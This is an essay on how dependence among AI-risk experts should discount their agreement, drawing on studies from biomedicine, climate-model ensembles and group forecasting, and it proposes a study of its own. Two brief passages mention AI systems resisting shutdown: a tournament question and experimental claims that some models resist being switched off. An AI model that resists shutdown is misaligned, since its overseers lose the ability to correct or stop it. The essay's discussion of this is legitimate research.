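Even a precise estimate of the correlation between experts' errors on test scores could be badly wrong for their errors on extinction. An expert can misjudge the risk of extinction by misjudging how fast AI will advance or how dangerous advanced AI would be. Suppose errors about speed account for a quarter of the variance in experts' errors about extinction, errors about danger account for the other three quarters, and only errors about speed affect forecasts of test scores. Two experts who share all of their error about speed and none about danger will then have an error correlation of 1 on test scores but only 0.25 on extinction. If they instead share all of their error about danger and none about speed, the correlation will be 0 on test scores and 0.75 on extinction.

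The tournament's results suggest that the two kinds of judgement are fairly separate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The 22 people who debated for eight weeks in 2023 failed to find a near-term question that would resolve much of their disagreement. One of their best questions was whether, by 2030, evaluators would find AI systems that could keep themselves running and resist being switched off outside a controlled setting. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the typical worried participant and the typical sceptic.

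Experts also get feedback on their forecasts of test scores, and the researchers in Steinhardt's contest evidently learned from it. Nobody gets feedback on extinction forecasts in time to use it, so a shared error about danger could last indefinitely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

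More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but some of those answers will rest on expert opinion. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level AI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made the larger error, but that result will depend on the judgement of someone whose writings helped to shape the experts' side of the debate.

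## Do close ties predict shared mistakes in fields where this can be checked?

Co-authorship, shared funders and shared reading are useful proxies for intellectual dependence only if people with such ties tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have checked this for AI risk experts. The studies that map their ties don't record their errors, and analyses of the tournaments that record their errors don't compare those errors with who works with whom. Researchers have measured both ties and errors in biomedicine and climate science, and psychologists have created ties between people in experiments to see how the ties affect their errors.

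### Drug and gene findings

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested 51,292 claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. The claims came from a public database that also lists the papers that reported each one. They checked the claims against a separate programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of drugs and measured how the cells' genes responded. The scientists who had published the claims had no influence on those measurements.

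A claim passed the test if the robots' results showed an effect in the same direction. 56% of claims passed, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Many drugs affect a gene differently depending on the type of cell and the dose, so Danchev and colleagues focused on the 21,181 claims for which the robots' results showed a consistent effect. Of these, 60% passed.

Claims with more support passed more often, but the improvement was smaller than we would expect if the papers were independent. The best-supported claims had an average of seven confirming papers and passed 45.5% more often than chance, or about 73% of the time. If each paper had a 60% chance of being right and all seven erred independently, the pass rate should have been about 94%. Two or three independent papers would be enough to produce 73%. This estimate is rough because few claims had so much support and some true claims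 will have failed through errors in the robots' measurements.

Those measurement errors can't easily explain why some well-supported claims did better than others. To investigate this, Danchev and colleagues took every pair of papers on a claim and divided the number of authors they shared by the total number of different authors. Two papers with five authors each, two of them shared, score 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. A claim's social independence is 1 minus the average score. They calculated independence of methods and of references the same way. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people worked on most of the papers about a claim and everyone else worked on only one.

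They then looked at 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the robots' data. The table compares claims at the two ends of each scale:

| Feature of the papers on a claim | Odds of passing at the highest value, relative to the lowest |
|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 |
| Independence of authors | 6.3 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 |
| Independence of references | 5.5 |
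| Centralisation | 0.36 |

An odds ratio of 6.3 would raise a 50% chance of passing to 86%. The study's model estimated that a widely supported claim was about 45% more likely to pass if a decentralised community had studied it than if a centralised one had. Even with many supporting papers, a claim studied only by a centralised community was about as likely to pass as a claim from a single paper.

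Two papers on the same claim also contradicted each other less often when they shared an author (1.1% of the time) than when they did not (11.1%). Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore have trusted papers with shared authors most, although independent authorship was the better sign that a claim would pass.

None of this proves that working together causes mistakes, because the pattern could also come from null results going unpublished. If a drug's effect is real, outside teams will tend to find it and publish. If it isn't, they will find nothing and may never write a paper, which leaves only the original team's papers on the subject. Under either explanation, a claim deserves less trust if only one circle of authors has confirmed it. But if null results go unpublished, the lack of papers from outsiders is informative. Something similar may happen with AI risk, since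 a machine-learning researcher who finds an argument for catastrophe weak will seldom write a paper to say so.

The odds ratios are less certain than they look because the regression treats the 2,493 claims as separate cases. The claims came from only 1,282 papers, and one faulty experiment could have produced several false claims. The different kinds of independence also overlap. When Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, support and centralisation accounted for most of what the others had seemed to predict. An investigator who discounted AI experts' agreement separately for shared co-authors, shared methods and shared references would probably discount it too much.

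### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have gone further and calculated an effective number from known errors. A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere and usually the oceans. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers combine the results of dozens of models partly because they expect different models to provide independent estimates. But research centres often build a new model from an existing one, sometimes one from another country, and give it a new name.

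Correcting for this first requires finding out which climate models are related. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, inferred these relationships from the models' output. They measured how similar the simulated temperatures or rainfall were, then built a tree by grouping the most similar models, then the most similar groups. The tree recovered many known relationships. Models were strongly alike if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. A later paper with the same main title found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors, though the newer models matched observations better.

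Two climate models may produce similar results because they share ancestry or because both are accurate. To establish ancestry, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the code itself, using publications, documentation and the modelling centres' websites. They covered 167 models, including 114 from the last three rounds of the international project that compares climate models. They recorded a model as a descendant of another if it had inherited its atmospheric code from that model. They focused on the atmosphere because clouds are the largest source of disagreement about future warming.

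Kuma and colleagues defined a family as all the climate models that descend from the same oldest ancestor, but applying this definition still required judgement. The two largest families share an ancestor, but the researchers counted them separately because they had split in the 1980s and had since become large and varied. Their draft has 14 families, while *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2023), a later presentation of the work, has 12. Anyone who traced the arguments for AI risk would have to make similar decisions, such as whether everything that goes back to Samuel Butler belongs to one lineage.

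The three largest families supplied about 70% of the model runs in the latest round, up from about half in the two rounds before. Kuma and colleagues attribute their size largely to access, since one has publicly available code and many European centres have a licence to use another. A family can therefore dominate the average without being the most accurate.

### From 24 models to an effective number

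A family tree shows which models might share mistakes. To measure how much they do share, Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999 on 35 quantities, such as temperature, rainfall and wind. At each point on a grid, they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided the difference by the observed variability there. This gave them a map of each model's errors for each quantity.

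They then calculated the correlation between each pair of error maps. The models had many errors in common. For rainfall from December to February, the correlation between a model's errors and the average error map ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical. Some of this common pattern may come from mistakes in the observations, which would look like errors in every model.

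The last step was to convert the correlations into an effective number of models. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which show how the variation among the maps divides into separate patterns. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues, the effective number is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective number of models equals 24 if no two error maps are correlated and 1 if all are identical. By this method, it was between three and four. When Pennell and Reichler removed the part of each model's errors that matched the average error map before calculating it, the effective number rose to 7.5, or 9 by their other method. They make these larger figures their main result because they wanted to study similarities beyond the errors that all the models share. But the smaller figure is more relevant to deciding how far to trust the models' agreement, because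 it includes those shared errors.

Even three or four is probably too high for judging the accuracy of the models' average, because the eigenvalue method measures how many different patterns of error the models have. If every pair of M models has the same correlation r, the eigenvalue formula becomes M ÷ [1 + (M − 1)r²]. The formula for the effective number of experts uses r instead of r², so it gives a lower figure. For 24 models to count as 3.5 by the eigenvalue method, r must be about 0.5. With that correlation, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent models.

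The figure of 7.5 may be too low an estimate of the effective number of models. Once Pennell and Reichler had removed the common errors, the correlations between models averaged close to zero, but the method squares them, so it counts negative correlations as dependence too. It also counts chance correlations, which are larger for quantities that vary smoothly across the map. If a map had the equivalent of 20 independent regions, 24 unrelated models would typically have an effective number of about 11. Smooth quantities did produce lower effective numbers than patchy ones such as rainfall. Pennell and Reichler say that both methods worked well on artificial data but don't show those tests.

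Pennell and Reichler also examined whether known ties explained the shared errors. After they removed the common errors, nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors, and the two models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Close ties therefore predicted shared mistakes. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six models to break up these pairs, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the shared error was among models with no such tie. They suggest this is because scientists everywhere design models in similar ways, with similar resolutions and similar approximations for processes too small to simulate directly.

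An investigator who measures dependence among AI risk experts through co-authors and employers could remove every pair with a recorded tie and still have a group whose members share most of their mistakes.

### How climate scientists weight the models

Scientists can use the family tree of the models' code to give related models less weight. Kuma and colleagues tried six weighting schemes. The simplest gives every model run the same weight. Four others divide the weight equally among models, institutes, countries or families, and the sixth divides it at each branch of the tree.

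They applied the schemes to the two latest generations of models, which disagree about climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. The table shows the typical difference between the generations' average feedbacks, in milliwatts per square metre for each degree of warming:

| What gets equal weight | Difference between generations |
|---|---|
| Each run | 67 |
| Each model | 56 |
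| Each institute | 92 |
| Each country | 82 |
| Each family | 37 |
| Each oldest ancestor, then each branch | 37 |

The choice of weighting scheme also affects the average warming that the models predict if carbon dioxide doubles. That average rose by 0.47°C from one generation of models to the next when each run had equal weight, but by only 0.06°C when the weights were based on the code's ancestry. The apparent increase may therefore have come largely from a few families with many models that predict high warming.

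This doesn't prove that weighting by ancestry gives more accurate answers, since the two generations could really differ. For the direct heating effect of carbon dioxide, weighting by ancestry made the gap between the generations larger. Grouping models by institute is easiest, but giving each institute equal weight made the generations look less alike than no correction did. Giving each employer equal weight could be just as misleading for AI experts if their mistakes come mainly from arguments that spread between employers.

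Ancestry doesn't predict a model's results equally well in every family. Models descended from the British Hadley Centre's code have very similar feedbacks, while feedbacks vary widely among the latest generation of models in the largest family. Applying the same discount to every family would therefore discount some models too much and others too little.

Climate scientists still often use plain averages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, based the projections in its 2007 report mostly on simple averages of the available models. In its sixth report, it stopped using the models' average to estimate how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It combined several lines of evidence instead, partly because several new models predicted more warming than the other evidence supported. It kept the simple average elsewhere in the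 report.

One alternative is to use one model from each institute, but this can discard models that are quite different and keep models from separate institutes that share code. Another is to give more weight to models that match past observations. Kuma and colleagues cite a comparison by Haughton and colleagues (2015) in which weighting by past performance improved the average but worsened the uncertainty estimate, while weighting for dependence improved both.

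Weighting for dependence can also make the average less accurate. If research centres copied a model because it was good, the size of its family is a sign of quality. Kuma and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the family's weight could then stop the average from converging on the truth. Coady made much the same point about people who choose their experts well.

### When people see each other's estimates

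Unlike climate models, experts talk to each other, and experiments on groups have led to different conclusions about whether this helps. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the other members' answers or the group's average, while others saw neither.

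Students who saw others' answers gave more similar answers themselves, but the group's average did not become meaningfully more accurate. The true answer was more likely to fall near the edge of the group's range or outside it, even though the students became more confident.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that seeing other people's answers could make a group more accurate. They recruited more than 1,300 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In decentralised groups, everyone had four contacts and saw the average of their answers. In centralised groups, one person was connected to everybody else. The decentralised groups' averages became more accurate. According to Danchev and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the central person's dominance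 tended to bias the centralised groups and make their averages less accurate.

The decentralised groups improved because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less. Suppose the true answer is 100, Ada guesses 100 and Ben guesses 140, so their average is 120. If each moves halfway towards the other, both end at 120 and the average stays the same. If Ada moves only a tenth of the way and Ben moves halfway, they end at 104 and 120, and the average improves to 112. If Ada moves halfway and Ben moves only a tenth of the way, they end at 120 and 136, and the average worsens to 128.

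In a centralised group, a person's influence depends on how many others can see their answer, as well as on how stubborn they are. If everyone can see Ben's answer and few can see anyone else's, his error spreads whether or not the others have good reason to trust him. The group becomes more accurate only if the person at the centre pulls the others towards the right answer.

Lorenz and colleagues may have found no improvement because accurate students weren't much more stubborn than the rest. With only 12 groups, a modest improvement would also have been hard to detect. The shape of the network doesn't explain the result, since none of their groups had a central member either.

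In both experiments, as in a Delphi study, people's final errors were more alike than their first ones, so even the groups that became more accurate became less independent.

Discussion improves opinions about AI risk when the people who hold firm are right. In the eight-week debate of 2023, the sceptics held firm and the worried group moved slightly towards them. That shift was an improvement if the true risk is low and a mistake if it is high, and nobody knows which. Discussion can also spread errors. If a few famous researchers on each side have most of the audience, the debate resembles Becker's centralised groups, and those researchers' errors will spread to others.

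### Which lessons carry over to AI risk

All of these studies could compare opinions or predictions with something outside the group, but no such standard exists for whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

| Field | What revealed the errors | Nearest equivalent for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and genes | Robots' measurements for 51,292 claims | Repeated experiments on existing AI systems |
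| Climate models | Observations of 35 quantities over two decades | Resolved forecasts about AI progress |
| Group estimates | Questions with known answers | Forecasting questions that resolve within months |

These equivalents would reveal mistakes about today's AI, which may differ from mistakes about extinction. Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem. Pennell and Reichler note that how well a model simulates the present climate may have little to do with the trends it predicts. But climate scientists can compare earlier projections with the warming that followed.

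The sizes of these effects therefore don't transfer to AI safety. It would be wrong to apply the 31% difference between centralised and decentralised communities to AI safety papers, or to assume that 24 AI experts count as only three or four independent ones because 24 climate models did. The direction of the biomedical result is more likely to apply, because the reasons for it aren't specific to biology. In any field, an author who misreads one experiment may misread the next, and outsiders who find no effect often don't publish.

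AI researchers could repeat the biomedical study on a small scale. An investigator would collect experimental claims about AI systems, such as that some models resist being shut down, and measure how much the papers supporting each claim overlap in authors, methods and references. Teams with no tie to those authors would then rerun the experiments on the same models and on new ones. If claims confirmed by only one circle of authors failed more often than other claims, that would show that co-authorship predicts shared error in at least one part of the field. The investigator should include sceptics' claims, such as that models cannot do a certain kind of reasoning, and score them the same way.

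Such a study would be cheaper than the biomedical one, because rerunning a test on an AI model needs no laboratory and safety researchers often release their code. Deciding what counts as a failure would be harder. For example, Nanda and Rajamanoharan disputed the explanation for why models resisted shutdown, so checking only whether the resistance recurred would have missed their objection.

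## What results would justify discounting the agreement, and what results would support it?

A shared funder, teacher or book is a reason to discount experts' agreement only if it makes them more likely to agree when they are wrong. For each kind of measurement, the table lists which results would justify a discount and which would support the agreement. The same criteria apply to agreement among worried experts and among sceptics.

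| What the investigator measures | Result that would lower the weight of agreement | Result that would raise it | Result that would change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Claims that only one circle of co-authors has confirmed fail more often than others when outsiders repeat the experiments | Such claims hold up as often as any others | The experts have more co-authors in common than chance would produce |
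| Citations and the descent of arguments | Chains of citations end in one text that nobody has checked | People who have not met the argument produce it themselves | Many authors cite the same text, including its critics |
| Employers and funders | People who lose a grant or leave a company drift away from the group's view, and similar colleagues do not | Their opinions change no more than their colleagues' | Most of the experts have the same funder |
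| Training and reading | Readers accept flawed arguments as often as sound ones | Readers accept the sound arguments and reject the flawed ones | People who know the literature are more worried than people who don't |
| Forecasts | Members of a camp tend to make the same errors | Their errors are almost unrelated | Their estimates are close together, but nobody knows the answer |
| Opinions on related questions | They agree on nearly everything, including questions the evidence leaves open | They argue about related questions but agree on the main one | They disagree about unrelated matters |

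Most published findings about AI risk experts, such as Coefficient Giving's share of the funding, belong in the right-hand column.

Finding no dependence supports the agreement only if the test could have detected it. A correlation of 0.1 caps the effective number of independent experts at ten, so a study that can't distinguish 0.1 from 0 can't show that a thousand experts are independent.

### Disagreement that supports a consensus

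Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement within a field can be a reason to trust what its members agree on, though people often treat it as a reason for distrust. Experts who agree too easily will probably agree on neighbouring questions too, whatever the evidence. If they disagree on those questions, they are less likely to be a group that agrees too easily.

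Dellsén shows that this holds exactly when disagreement on the related questions is more likely if the experts' agreement is justified than if it isn't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a group has good grounds for its consensus. Suppose also that groups with good grounds disagree about related questions 80% of the time, and groups without them 40% of the time. If the listener learns that this group does disagree, they should raise their estimate from 60% to 75%.

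In 1956 a panel of geneticists for the US National Academy of Sciences published an agreed account of the dangers of atomic radiation. According to a historical study that Dellsén cites, the panel concealed how much its members disagreed on related issues, apparently because they feared losing authority. If Dellsén is right, the disagreement they concealed may have been evidence for the account they agreed on.

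Dellsén's condition fails if a group allows argument about everything except the premise that people had to accept to join. Worried AI researchers disagree about how likely catastrophe is, when it might come and what governments should do. But if their group works this way, they would be just as likely to disagree about dates whether or not the premise was sound. An investigator could test for this by checking whether people who come to reject the premise still receive grants and invitations. Sceptics who argue about how AI works but all assume it will remain a tool need the same test.

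### Sixty experts who agree

Suppose sixty experts all accept a claim about AI risk. Forty belong to one lineage, meaning that their arguments descend from the same source, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The other twenty reached the claim by scattered routes, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Errors in the lineage are unrelated to errors among the scattered experts. By the formula for the effective number of experts, the forty count as

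40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.5) = 1.95

and the twenty count as

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 6.90

The sixty therefore count as about 9 independent experts, and the scattered twenty supply about 7 of them.

Suppose each expert would accept the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the sixty experts were independent, their agreement would multiply a listener's odds by about 37 billion. The agreement of the actual sixty multiplies the odds by about 36, raising a listener's probability from 10% to 80%.

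Both correlations are invented, so the table shows how the effective number, and the listener's final probability, change with them:

| Correlation within the lineage | Scattered experts at 0 | Scattered experts at 0.1 | Scattered experts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.5 (over 99%) | 11.4 (92%) | 8.7 (79%) |
| 0.5 | 22.0 (over 99%) | 8.8 (80%) | 6.1 (57%) |
| 0.8 | 21.2 (over 99%) | 8.1 (75%) | 5.4 (50%) |

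If the correlation within the lineage is 0.2 instead of 0.5, its forty members count as 4.5 instead of 2, and the listener ends at 92%. The correlation among the scattered experts matters more, because the total falls from 22 to 6 as that correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. An investigator with limited time would therefore learn more by measuring how independent the scattered experts are than by studying the well-known lineage, which is what critics and defenders of AI safety mostly argue about.

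The total also depends on the assumption that the errors of lineage members are uncorrelated with those of the scattered experts. If the correlation is 0.1 between any lineage member and any scattered expert, the sixty experts count as 7.1 independent experts, and the forty lineage members add only 0.2 to what the twenty scattered experts supply alone.

Wu proposes the same kind of discount for computer systems and applies it separately to each block of sources with a common origin, because a single discount for everyone penalises the independent sources. Here the average correlation over all pairs is 0.23, so a single discount would count the sixty as 4.1 independent sources. Wu describes the discount as a heuristic that is exact only when the correlation is 0 or close to 1, so the percentages in the table are rough.

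### How much dependence can a majority survive?

Experts seldom all agree, so a listener also needs to know when a majority deserves more trust than a single expert. Rasmus Jaksland examined this question for philosophers in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*. Some philosophers hold that people should suspend judgement when equally competent colleagues disagree with them. Thomas Kelly replied that the numbers on each side matter. In his example, 50 people who are each right 60% of the time split 30 to 20, and the larger side is right with a probability above 98%. That figure holds only if all 50 judge independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, Wu's discount reduces the probability to about two thirds.

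Jaksland considered how often a majority will be right before anyone knows how the vote went. An exact answer would require the full pattern of dependence among the voters, so he used a lower bound that Ladha published in 1992, which holds for any pattern. For voters who are each right with probability p, and who have an effective number of m, the bound is equivalent to this:

(p − 0.5)² ÷ [(p − 0.5)² + p(1 − p) ÷ m]

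The majority is certain to be right more often than one member if m is greater than p² ÷ (p − 0.5)². The required effective number rises steeply as the members become less reliable:

| How often each member is right | Effective number the group must exceed | Highest average correlation in a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 12.3 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 36 | 0.03 |
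| 55% | 121 | 0.008 |

Jaksland concludes that a large group will beat its average member by at least 5% if the correlation is below 0.1 and the members are right between 78% and 90% of the time. If the correlation is above 0.15, the guaranteed gain is at most 3%. A majority may still do better than a single member outside these limits, because these guarantees are based on the worst pattern of dependence, which may never occur in practice.

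For AI risk, the more doubtful number is how often the experts are right. Jaksland could assume that philosophers are right at least 70% of the time because the argument he was answering starts from the premise that their beliefs were reasonable before they learned of the disagreement. Nobody can assume the same of extinction forecasts. If experts are right only 60% of the time, even a correlation of 0.03 removes the guarantee. If they are right less than half the time, making the group larger and more independent makes the majority less likely to be right.

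The bound also shows why it matters to identify lineages before counting votes. Suppose the sixty experts in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time. A simple vote among them has an effective number of 4.1, below the required 7.1. A vote that gives the forty experts a combined weight of 22%, instead of 67%, has an effective number of 8.8 and is right at least 83% of the time.

Even when the members of a group judge independently, their majority can't be right more often than their shared evidence is. Jaksland supposed that the evidence on a philosophical question points to the right answer 85% of the time and that each philosopher interprets it correctly 78.5% of the time, which makes each philosopher right 70% of the time. If they had nothing in common except the evidence, a majority of 94 philosophers would be right 85% of the time, and a majority of 931 would do no better. Similarly,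 if today's AI systems are a misleading guide to later ones, adding more experts who independently interpret the same test results won't correct the mistake.

Jaksland proposes measuring dependence by asking philosophers many questions and counting how often each pair agrees. This would not work, because it would count agreement that comes from accuracy as dependence. Two independent philosophers who are each right 78.5% of the time agree on 66.2% of questions, but by his calculation, any figure above 63.8% means too much dependence for the majority to keep its guarantee.

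### Objections to discounting

Biologists learn from the same few textbooks, and hardly anyone trusts them less for it. A good source makes everyone who relies on it more accurate, but a listener should still count it only once. If a textbook is right 95% of the time, a claim's appearance in it has a likelihood ratio of 19, and so does the agreement of a thousand biologists who know only what it says. Agreement between two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time has a ratio of 16, and agreement among three has a ratio of 64, so the textbook outweighs two such experts but not three. Biologists' agreement is worth far more than 19 because many of them have done experiments that could have contradicted the textbook. Readers of Bostrom or Omohundro also add weight to the argument if they have tested it and would have reported a failure.

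Dependence among the worried experts is not evidence against their beliefs. Even if errors were perfectly correlated within the lineage and within the scattered group, the sixty experts would still count as two, and the listener who began at 10% would end at 20%. Discounting the agreement moves listeners back towards the estimate they held before hearing from the experts. They then have to defend that estimate with evidence about AI, whether it was 0.1% or 50%.

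A reader who can judge the arguments directly may not need to count experts, which is a good objection to relying on lists of names. But judging the arguments and also counting experts creates another risk of double counting. Suppose a reader finds Good's argument about self-improving machines convincing, and then becomes more confident because many experts accept it too. If those experts were merely convinced by reading the same argument, their agreement adds evidence only to the extent that they would have noticed flaws the reader missed. Most readers will also need help with some steps, such as whether a particular training method gives a system lasting goals. For those steps, whether the experts judged the specific technical question independently matters more than whether they reached the conclusion independently.

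Tracing where an opinion came from can also become an attack on the people who hold it, as happened in climate science. In 2006 the statistician Edward Wegman led a report for Joe Barton, a US congressman who doubted global warming. According to Vergano (2011), in *Climate study gets pulled over plagiarism*, the report and a later journal article claimed that climate scientists favoured one another's work because they collaborated too closely, and suggested that this had led to the consensus on warming. The article recommended that leading scientists work with their former students instead of with each other. The journal decided to retract it in 2011 after complaints of plagiarism, which Wegman's lawyer denied. One university committee reprimanded Wegman and another found no misconduct, according to Retraction Watch's *Climate science critic Wegman reprimanded by one university committee*.

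Plagiarism would not make the Wegman team's network analysis wrong, but the analysis had a separate flaw. *Shhh! The story that 'sceptics' don't want you to read* (CCCEP, 2011), from a British climate research centre, describes it as an analysis of papers by Michael Mann and others who had studied the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures. *Adventures in social network analysis approaching the finale* (Quiggin, 2011) points out that the team started with Mann at the centre, so their main result was that he had written a paper with each of his co-authors. A search that started with Yudkowsky or LeCun would have the same flaw.

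The precedent is a reason to measure dependence properly rather than not at all. Investigators can choose the population without starting from anyone they suspect, apply the same measures to both camps, and publish results about groups instead of individuals. Politicians could still quote the results selectively.

A fair discount must also apply to sceptics, and using the same measure for everyone doesn't guarantee that it will. *Clouding Climate Science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2022) compared 270 lead authors of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with 57 contributors to reports from a rival panel that disputes its conclusions. The IPCC authors had an average of 3.4 co-authors within the network, while the contrarians had an average of 0.26, and 48 of the 57 had none. Relying on co-authorship alone would therefore discount the climate scientists' agreement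 heavily and the contrarians' hardly at all. But co-authorship doesn't capture the contrarians' shared involvement in a series of reports whose main sponsors include the Heartland Institute, a think tank that promotes free-market policies.

Part of the gap comes from group size. A climate panel author had 269 potential co-authors in the same camp, while a contrarian had 56. The climate scientists had thirteen times as many links, but less than three times as many per potential co-author. The papers also stop in 2008, while the rival panel's reports run from 2009 to 2018, so the network omits any later collaboration between contrarians. An AI sceptic who writes alone could look independent for similar reasons, even if they took many arguments from other sceptics.

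Applying the discount to both sides can make a majority much less important. Suppose thirty sceptics oppose the sixty experts. Twenty of the sceptics share a premise, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The errors of the other ten have a correlation of 0.1. The thirty then count as 7.2 independent experts and the sixty as 8.8, so the majority shrinks from two to one to about 1.2 to one.

### Experts as checks on one another

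Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that independent experts are useful for finding one another's mistakes as well as for adding to the number who agree. Wright first rejects Dellsén's proof, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, that agreement is more reliable when experts judge for themselves. The proof assumes that a close-knit group and a more autonomous one are equally likely to agree on a true claim. But a close-knit group agrees more often overall, so the assumption implies that all of its extra agreement is on false claims.

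Dependence between experts can make their agreement weaker or stronger evidence, depending on whether it leads them to agree more often on false claims or on true ones. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and two experts who work apart both accept it 50% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Their agreement then makes the claim 83% likely. Two experts who confer will agree more often. If all the extra agreement is on false claims, and they both accept a false claim 30% of the time, their agreement makes the claim only 62.5% likely. If it is all on true claims, and they both accept a true claim 70% of the time, their agreement makes the claim 87.5% likely.

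Wright's alternative argument relies on how groups find errors. A group that examines a claim from a wider range of relevant viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake, which Wright calls critical triangulation. This requires experts to have different skills and knowledge, and to use them instead of deferring to a colleague. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person who checks the same evidence ten times. To judge how a policy will affect unemployment, Wright would rather consult a central bank economist, an experimental economist and a sociologist than three economists from the same central bank.

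A variation on the logic exam shows what different viewpoints can add. One checker who catches half of Beth's mistakes raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 8, as before. Adding a second checker with the same training who catches the same half leaves the ratio at 8, but adding one with different training who catches half of the remaining mistakes raises it to 16.

Experts can check one another's work even if they talk to one another. In Wright's account, an expert who changes her mind because a colleague explained a good reason has still judged for herself. A sceptic who spends months with safety researchers may therefore become a more useful critic, even though her opinion is less useful as a separate one. An investigator should record who tried to refute an argument, what skills they had and what they found. If machine-learning engineers, economists and biologists had each tried to refute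 the argument for catastrophic AI risk and failed, the agreement among experts would deserve more weight, even if those critics had discussed the argument with one another.

Wright cautions that although more autonomous groups are less likely to agree on a falsehood, they are probably also less likely to agree at all. Their agreement is therefore better evidence only if the additional viewpoints reduce false agreement by a larger proportion than they reduce agreement overall.

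### A study that could begin now

Researchers could begin measuring dependence among AI risk experts without first settling whether AI will cause extinction. They should choose participants by a rule that doesn't depend on who knows whom. For example, they could recruit 100 people at random from each of four lists: authors of alignment papers, authors at the main machine-learning conferences, authors at the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and forecasters with a public record. They could add everyone quoted on catastrophic AI risk by ten named newspapers in a given year. Participants would estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe at the start, and the researchers would use those estimates to define the camps. A worried researcher and a sceptic should lead the study together.

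Researchers should register the sample, measures and thresholds before collecting data. Navaie has done this for a study of alignment papers, with a plan that specifies a random sample of at least 30 papers from four research areas, five yes-or-no markers of good practice, and two coders for each paper. Navaie also promises to log any departures from the plan publicly. In the pilot, none of the ten papers cited independent verification, but nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance, so someone who chose the marker after seeing the results could have praised or condemned the same papers.

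Participants would explain in their own words why they are or aren't worried before they see any list of arguments. Working alone, they would then answer about 100 forecasting questions that resolve within a year. Half would concern AI and half other subjects, to show whether people share errors about AI in particular or are generally optimistic or pessimistic. Next they would judge several short arguments, some for worry and some for reassurance, without knowing that half contain a planted flaw. A reading inventory would come last, so that its titles don't influence the other answers. Meanwhile, the investigators would compile each person's co-authors, employers, funders and mentors from public records.

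The main test is whether pairs with closer ties make more similar errors. The investigators would compare the result with those from thousands of random shuffles of people's places in the network. They would also estimate the average error correlation within each camp and between camps, without removing any bias that all members share. With 100 questions, the correlation for a single pair would be uncertain by about 0.1. For a camp of 50 members all equally affected by one shared error, an average correlation of 0.1 would be uncertain by about 0.02 if the questions were unrelated, and by about 0.03 if they were so closely related that they amounted to only 25 separate questions.

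The investigators would have to choose thresholds before seeing the data, and people could reasonably disagree about them. One option is to discount a camp's agreement if its average correlation is clearly above 0.14, the point where a very large group of experts who are right 80% of the time loses its guarantee. They could treat a correlation clearly below 0.05 as support, since a large group would then count as nearly 20 independent experts or more. Anything in between would be inconclusive. If ties don't predict shared errors, the investigators should not discount individual experts for having ties, even if the camp as a whole needs a discount.

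The published results should include participants' reasons as well as their votes. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that when scientists lack a consensus, they should not simply report what the majority thinks, because this can obscure the justifications and evidence behind different views. Readers who see the reasons can tell whether forty experts all gave the same argument or gave twelve different ones.

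### Privacy and likely failures

Publishing all the data would expose the participants, even without their names. Co-authorship records are public, so anyone could identify a person with 14 co-authors and three former employers by matching the pattern. They could then look up that person's funders, reading and private estimate of extinction risk. A company might learn that an employee thinks its product is likely to kill people, or a funder might learn that a grant recipient doubts its reasons for giving money. The investigators could publish the questions, code and group results openly, report ties between pairs of participants only in broad bands, and keep the individual records in an archive for approved researchers. Participants should be able to withdraw before publication. These protections would make it harder for outsiders to check the work, which is a serious drawback in a study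 about whether experts check one another.

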